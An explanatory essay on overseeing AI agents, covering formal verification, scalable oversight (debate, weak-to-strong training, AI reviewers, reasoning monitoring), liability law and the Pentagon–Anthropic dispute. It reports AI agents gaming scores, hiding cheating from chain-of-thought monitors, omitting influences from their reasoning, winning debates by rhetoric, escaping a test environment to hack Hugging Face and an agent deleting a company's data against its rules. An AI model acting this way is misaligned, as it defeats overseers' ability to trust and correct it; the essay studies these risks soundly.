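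In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 results with code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

Checking the statement can also be hard. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it.

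A proof in Lean may also differ from the one in the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The mismatch doesn't undermine the theorem that Lean checked, but a mathematician who learns the argument from the paper learns one that Lean did not check.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he doesn't know such a result is true until he has studied it himself. That is a reasonable standard for knowing mathematics. Control requires less, because as long as Ines's program never gives an overdose, she doesn't need to know why.

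### No crash on any input

The same method works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Engineers had been testing these libraries by fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see if it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted the fuzzing tests into formal statements, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

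A proof covers every input within its limits, including those that fuzzing never tries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash guarantee is limited to 239 ways into the code and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux.

A program that never crashes can still give the wrong answer. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the machine. Their company sells verification work, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but they are right that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification under the chosen model.

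Suppose the agent proves that Ines's program never gives more than 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The proof is valid, but nurses on one ward enter weights in pounds. They enter a 70-kilogram patient's weight as 154, so the program may allow 1,540 milligrams when the limit should be 700. No proof about the code would reveal this, but a pharmacist might well think of it. Ines can control the program without understanding it if she understands the statement that was proved and how people will use the program.

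Nobody can specify in logic what counts as success for most of what agents do, such as writing a tactful email or drawing up a fair shortlist. Researchers have therefore developed other methods, called scalable oversight, to help people judge work they do not understand.

### Smaller pieces

One approach is to split the work into parts a person can check. For each dose, Ines could have the agent show how it converted the weight, estimated kidney function, looked up the standard dose and adjusted it. She can check each stage with a calculator. In mathematics, training a model on feedback about each step can work better than training it on feedback about the final answer alone, according to earlier work cited in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cautions that open-ended agent work often has no steps that anyone can mark right or wrong.

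If the parts are still too hard, AI can help the person judge them. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and others proposed in 2018, people train models to judge simple tasks, then use those models to help judge harder ones. A mistake in the early models can then affect every later level.

Another way is to divide the supervision among experts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who can't say which answer is right but can rule one out. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure it isn't the heart.

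Suppose each question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the AI answers wrongly, it will pick the ruled-out answer a third of the time. If it picks the ruled-out answer on 10% of the questions, it is wrong on about 30% of them. The hospital can then estimate the AI's accuracy, even though no single expert could have marked its answers. It still doesn't know which of the AI's other answers are wrong.

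Splitting work also hides mistakes between the parts. The dose program might do every stage correctly but round the result too early, so the error grows in the next stage.

### A student better than its teacher

People may be able to train a model that is better than they are. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers then check whether the stronger model repeats those mistakes or performs better than the weak one.

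They measure this by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A student that scores 75% after training on the teacher's labels has recovered three-quarters of it.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* compares people and AI agents at improving the method. Two researchers recovered 23% of the gap between two small models in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents also gamed the scoring in ways Anthropic had not expected, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

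The student also learns its teacher's consistent mistakes. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of learning, that improvement levels off at a point set by the teacher's bias. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) that the student often does worse than its teachers when conditions change after training. If Ines marks the agent's answers and her errors are random, the agent may learn to do better than she does, but if she is always wrong about one drug, it will probably learn that mistake.

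### Two models and a judge

Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate in 2018 to help a weak supervisor. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. The judge should only have to follow the point in dispute. If one model presents a calculation of a million steps and the other claims it contains a mistake, the second model says which half contains the first wrong step, then which half of that half, and after 20 rounds the judge has a single step to check.

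Debate between two AIs helps a supervisor only if the one criticizing an answer can find the mistake in it. In an obfuscated argument, the flaw lies somewhere in a long chain of reasoning and neither debater can find it. In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but helped less when everyone saw the same evidence.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on non-experts. Across all its experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and the person could question it, accuracy didn't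 improve.

The judges scored 57.6%, only 7.6 points above what a coin toss would score. Combining the votes of several judges, weighted by how confident they were, raised the figure to 65.3%. AI judges started higher but had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

Debaters can also win by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, one side padded its argument, used jargon, slipped in fallacies or pressed its first impression of the case. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Of the manipulated debates, the study used only those that had swayed at least one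 AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less misleading. But training a model to win debates would reward it for discovering such tricks.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model judging its answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers.

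The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In earlier trials with no limit, it wrote longer and longer arguments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit stops this but may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

### Reviewers and written reasoning

In a simpler arrangement, one model reviews another's work. Claude Code's automated check, for example, caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did. If Ines refused such help because she didn't understand how the reviewing model worked, she would probably catch fewer mistakes.

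In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to accept its view without checking. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

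Ines may not be able to do what those three judges did. If the reviewer tells her that line 212 divides by zero, she can check by running the program with the input it names, but she can only decide whether to believe a claim that the design is unsound.

She could also read the agent's reasoning. Many models write out their thoughts before they act, and these are better evidence than the explanation Crane's agent wrote after deleting his data. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found that a weaker model could detect a stronger model's cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. When they penalised the stronger model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing those thoughts down.

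A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, even when nobody has penalised the reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

Reading an explanation can make a reviewer worse at catching errors. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers, with and without a justification. A plain, plausible explanation lowered their rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. An explanation written to persuade did not lower the rate more than the plain one did, so an honest but mistaken agent could mislead its reviewer as badly as a manipulative one.

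Single reviewers are already common, but the more elaborate methods are not. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### One step back

If Ines can't judge the program herself and approves it because an AI reviewer passed it, she needs to know whether the reviewer is reliable. That may be easier to judge, because one reviewer can check thousands of programs and build up a record. But its record of catching easy mistakes won't help her if it misses the same hard ones as the agent.

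Suppose the agent gets 10% of its jobs wrong, and the reviewer would also get 10% wrong. The number of mistakes the reviewer misses depends on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

| Correlation | Jobs where both are wrong | Agent's mistakes that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 68% |
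| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 21% |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among people is 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting may exaggerate how closely the models' errors are correlated, since any sensible forecaster is wrong when something unlikely happens. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs of models on judging whether claims were true and found a correlation of only 0.25, about as high as among people. The paper notes that errors may be more closely correlated when one model reviews what another has written.

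Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the best judges shared most of their mistakes. Ines could choose a reviewer from a different developer, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But the same paper found that accurate models also share more errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, reviewers will become less independent as people come to need them more.

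To decide between the two camps, researchers would have to measure how often an agent and its reviewer are both wrong on work that people can't judge, which is difficult without knowing the right answers. A supervisor can catch some errors without them, for instance by asking a model about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But if the agent and the reviewer both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the supervisor can't use this test to tell them apart from two models that are right.

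Some questions can be answered without relying on another model's opinion. Researchers can check forecasts against what happened, use a proof checker to settle some questions in mathematics and programming, and plant faults for reviewers to find. If correlations on such tests stayed within the human range as models improved, an AI auditor would be about as independent as a human one, and the sceptics would have to rely on the argument that it isn't accountable. If the correlations kept rising, Ines would learn less and less from a reviewer's approval.

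She can run a small version of this test herself. She could ask a programmer to hide 20 dosing errors in copies of the program and count how many the reviewer finds. She could also compare the program's doses with patients' blood tests after the hospital starts using it. Both would give her evidence about the reviewer that doesn't come from another AI model, and a reason to replace it if it does badly. But the hidden errors will only be ones a person thought of, and the blood tests come after patients have taken the drug.

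## Must the person held responsible be the one with the power to act?

Suppose Ines approves the dosing program after testing it, and it then gives a patient an overdose. Her signature is on the approval form, so the hospital's managers have an obvious person to blame. But she didn't write the program, couldn't read it and may have had no practical way to find the error. Some philosophers and lawyers think it is unjust to hold her responsible unless she had real power over the outcome. Others would hold somebody responsible even if that person couldn't have prevented the harm, because people who expect to be held responsible have a reason to be careful.

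If people can be held responsible only when they had enough power to act, and nobody did, the patient bears the loss. Dropping that requirement could mean that an innocent person has to bear the loss instead.

### The lift that learned

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual gives the operator this control by telling her what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't normally explode.

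No manufacturer can fully describe in a manual how a machine will behave if the machine rewrites its own rules as it works. In Matthias's example, a lift in an office tower learns from traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's manager did nothing wrong. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own program since the sale, so it could not have predicted the delay. Matthias concludes that neither of them can justly be held responsible, and calls such cases the responsibility gap.

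Matthias thinks supervision doesn't close the responsibility gap, because a person cannot supervise a machine that knows more than she does or works too fast for her. He gives the example of a control system for 16 lifts. He also thinks society won't give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after the sale. The model behind the PocketOS agent didn't keep learning, although its developer still couldn't have predicted the deletion. Matthias also says that a machine learning by trial and error is bound to make mistakes, so the manufacturer can foresee that the lift will strand some passengers, though not which ones. He dismisses such statistics because even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, he says, that is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. He may be right about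 blame, but an insurer can work out the cost of errors from the error rate alone.

### The nearest human

In practice, people often find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

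One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when it was draining through a jammed valve. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe that set off the accident, but the early headlines were about human error.

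Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, only to start again whenever the pilots began to correct the mistake. American news reports focused on the pilots, though Airbus had known about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

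Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the only recognised fault is hers, even if few people could have succeeded. A company could blame the supervisor of its AI agents in the same way. A supervisor who gets 180 approval requests an hour will miss some dangerous ones, and the log will show that she approved them. Britain's law on self-driving cars partly guards against this by giving the user-in-charge immunity while the car drives itself.

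Elish studies public blame, mainly in America, not legal liability. A few famous accidents can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, probably because the technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction and the manufacturer's fault was clear by the time the story came out.

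Her newest case did end in a criminal conviction. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after Uber's software misidentified the pedestrian and while the safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The driver had some power to act, since she could have watched the road and braked. But Uber had chosen to switch off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was driving and to rely on one person's attention.

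### Making someone pay anyway

Strict liability makes a person pay for harm without proof of fault, so its supporters can accept that nobody was to blame and still hold someone liable. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. The economist Steven Shavell added in 1980 that strict liability affects how often people do something risky as well as how carefully they do it.

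Suppose a company's agent does 1,000 jobs a day and each saves the company $2. The company takes every precaution a court would think to ask about, but 1 job in 10,000 still does $30,000 of harm to an outsider, an average of $3 a job. If the company has to pay for harm only when it is careless, it gains $2,000 a day while outsiders lose $3,000. If it has to pay for all the harm, it loses $1,000 a day, so it will stop using the agent or find a safer way to do the work.

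Perhaps the company could cut the accident rate to 1 in 30,000 by restricting the agent's permissions, at a cost of 50 cents a job. The expected harm would fall to $1 a job, and the company would make 50 cents on each job after paying for the harm and the restrictions. Victims might never learn of this precaution, so they couldn't prove that the company was careless to leave it out. Under strict liability they don't have to prove carelessness, and the company saves money by looking for such precautions itself.

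In this example the company has no power over any single job once it has started, but it can choose the agent, the permissions and the number of jobs. Strict liability improves safety only if the person who pays has some power of this kind. If the hospital made Ines pay for every overdose, she could do little except refuse to approve programs. Making the hospital or the developer pay would change more, since they decide how much testing to fund and whether to use the program.

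The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, because both can base responsibility on some power to act. Matthias looks for someone who could have prevented the particular outcome, while strict liability can apply to someone who could have made such outcomes rarer. French judges set a limit on this liability in *Franck*, when they ruled that a car's owner was not liable because a thief had taken all power over the car.

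The incentive also fails if the person who must pay has too little money. A start-up with $1 million has much the same reason to avoid a $50 million accident as a $1 million one, since either would ruin it. Compulsory insurance helps if insurers charge more for dangerous agents. A person can also have a duty to pay without being to blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but a legal system could close the responsibility gap for victims without showing that anyone did wrong. Similarly, the professor who must explain a leak she couldn't have foreseen is answerable without being at fault.

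### Keeping the signature and losing control

Where the law does require fault, courts have to decide how much power is enough. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta's 2026 paper *When Humans Retain the Signature but Lose Control* addresses this for decisions that people make with AI, comparing Spain and France. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), it argues that a human signature doesn't prove human control. The person must have had a material capacity to control the process, and a court must also ask whether she used it. The paper proposes four conditions:

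- Access to the relevant information.
- Functional understanding of the system.
- A real possibility of contradicting it.
- Effective power to intervene.

Ines could meet all four without reading code, if "functional understanding" means knowing what the program does and where it may fail. But suppose the developer doesn't give her the test results, and her manager tells her to approve the program by Friday. She still signs the form, but she lacks information and can't really contradict anyone.

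These conditions resemble those that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, but leave out the overseer's intentions. That makes sense in a test for fault, since a person who had the power to prevent harm but didn't care to use it is a good candidate for blame. Silva Urdaneta treats traceability separately, as a source of evidence. A perfect log of Ines's approvals would record what she signed but wouldn't give her more control.

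Poor oversight alone doesn't make anyone liable, because the victim must also show that it caused the harm. Ines's test of 50 doses had only about a 5% chance of revealing the program's error, so if she had skipped it, the patient would probably have suffered the overdose anyway. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts might sometimes use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates a person for a lost opportunity to avoid harm. If the injury cost €100,000 and a court accepted a chance that small, the patient would get about €5,000.

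If Ines lacked control, the court must find out who controlled the technical, organisational and decisional conditions that mattered, because liability does not pass automatically to the hospital or the developer. For example, the developer may have hidden a known fault, or the hospital may have set an impossible deadline. The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act can help a judge decide what reasonable care required, but on Silva Urdaneta's reading, breaching them doesn't by itself create liability.

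This is fairer to Ines than blaming whoever signed, but harder on the patient. He would have to find out what happened inside two organisations, and might then learn that each had controlled part of it and neither had been careless.

### How current law divides control

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, without requiring victims to prove fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

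Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new directive extends liability for as long as the product remains within the "manufacturer's control". Control includes making or authorising changes to the product, and also merely being able to supply software updates, directly or through another company. If an update makes a home assistant delete a family's photographs, its maker can't escape liability by showing that the assistant worked when it was sold. The maker may also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

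Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, so the lift's manufacturer couldn't escape liability just by saying that the lift had changed its own program. The executive still wouldn't recover anything, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a missed business opportunity. PocketOS couldn't have used the directive either, because only individuals can claim and it excludes data used for professional purposes.

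California has dealt with the lift manufacturer's argument more directly. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still contest liability by disputing causation, pointing to someone else's fault, or arguing that the agent's unpredictability made the harm unforeseeable.

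Andrew Ferguson, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. He also said in September 2026 that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what someone told it to do. Brinsa points out that PocketOS complicates this claim, because its agent broke written rules but never exceeded the access it had.

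A case from July 2026 fits Ferguson's description even less well. OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Farrar (2026) writes in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that this surprised the people who had built the agents. OpenAI could still be held responsible, because it had chosen the test and built the environment that the agents escaped from.

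Ferguson would also limit developers' liability for what their tools do. As an FTC commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought a company that provides a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it illegally. Brinsa thinks direction, knowledge, control and conduct are what matter to Ferguson. Rytr had little control over what its customers did with the reviews, whereas OpenAI ran its own agents.

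Juries sometimes have to divide responsibility by percentage. In 2019 a Tesla in Florida drove through a junction on Autopilot and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone, with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

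The jury did not treat the driver as a crumple zone, although he was the nearest human and plainly careless. But its percentages measure fault, not power. The driver could have prevented the crash by braking, and Tesla might also have prevented it by not letting Autopilot run on that road. So each may have had the power to prevent all the harm, even though their shares of fault had to add up to 100%.

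Most of these rules apply to developers only in some circumstances. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

### A supplier's power over the Pentagon's AI

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer is responsible for a product if it can update it. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, much the same ability became a reason to exclude the developer.

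The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic thought that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

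Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. After Anthropic refused his terms, he accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint must decide how the military fights, within the law. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or change Claude in the middle of an operation. He also said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its restrictions. A commander can't plan an operation around a tool if its supplier may refuse to let her use it when the time comes.

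Anthropic replied that it had no such power over a model already in use. In the California case, the government did not rebut evidence that control was divided as follows.

| Power over Claude on Pentagon systems | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Training each new version | Anthropic |
| Testing a version before use | The Pentagon and outside cloud providers |
| Seeing what users asked | Not Anthropic |
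| Changing or shutting down a version in use | Not Anthropic |
| Setting the terms of use | Both, since each had to agree to the contract |
| Removing Claude from military systems | The Pentagon |

The two restrictions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor check whether the Pentagon was keeping them. During the case, the government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic might interfere with a running model and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version.

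### Two courts on who may shape a model

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August, finding that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. One of the two laws covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that this law applies to covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

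On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. That law, passed in 2018, covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. They also thought its lack of a remote off-switch didn't settle the matter, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever.

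The appeals court majority was right that a developer can influence a system it can't access, just as an employer who trains staff has some power over what they do after they leave the building. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. At least one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

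But the majority's reasoning is very broad. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association. Every developer controls its models in that sense when it trains them. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in openly insisting on limits, so a supplier that kept quiet about its power might look safer than one that explained it.

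In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The government could have dealt with an unwelcome contract term in the ordinary way, by buying from someone else. It answered that contractors might still build Claude into the systems they supply.

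The designation under the 2018 law remains in place. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

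### Whose control

Nobody wanted the deletion at PocketOS, so people could call the agent out of control without saying whose control they meant. But Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted different things from the same model. Suppose an officer asks Claude to select and attack targets without human approval, and it refuses because of its training. Anthropic could say its controls had worked, while the Pentagon could say it had lost control of its own system.

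Each party has some claim to control. The developer knows best how the model behaves and where it fails, and may be liable for its defects. The deployer chose to use the agent and gave it access to the deployer's systems. The user gave the agent its task and may be the first to see it go wrong. The state can claim authority through elections and laws, and is accountable for the force its soldiers use. In the Pentagon case, the state was also the deployer, so it had a customer's interest in getting what it paid for and the power to punish a supplier that refused.

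A design that gives one party more control can take control from another. If an agent obeys only its user, the developer can't stop the user from misusing it. If the developer can override every user, a hospital or an army that uses the agent depends on a company it may not trust. Saying that an agent "accepts correction" or "has a human in the loop" doesn't settle who has control unless it's clear which human is meant.

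The Pentagon wanted sole authority over how it used Claude, but that would not have given it full control over what Claude did. If a version of Claude trained by Anthropic had then chosen the wrong target, the military would have made the decision to use Claude, and Anthropic's training would have influenced Claude's choice of target. Allowing "all lawful uses" settles who may give the order, but not how the military and Anthropic should share responsibility for the mistake.
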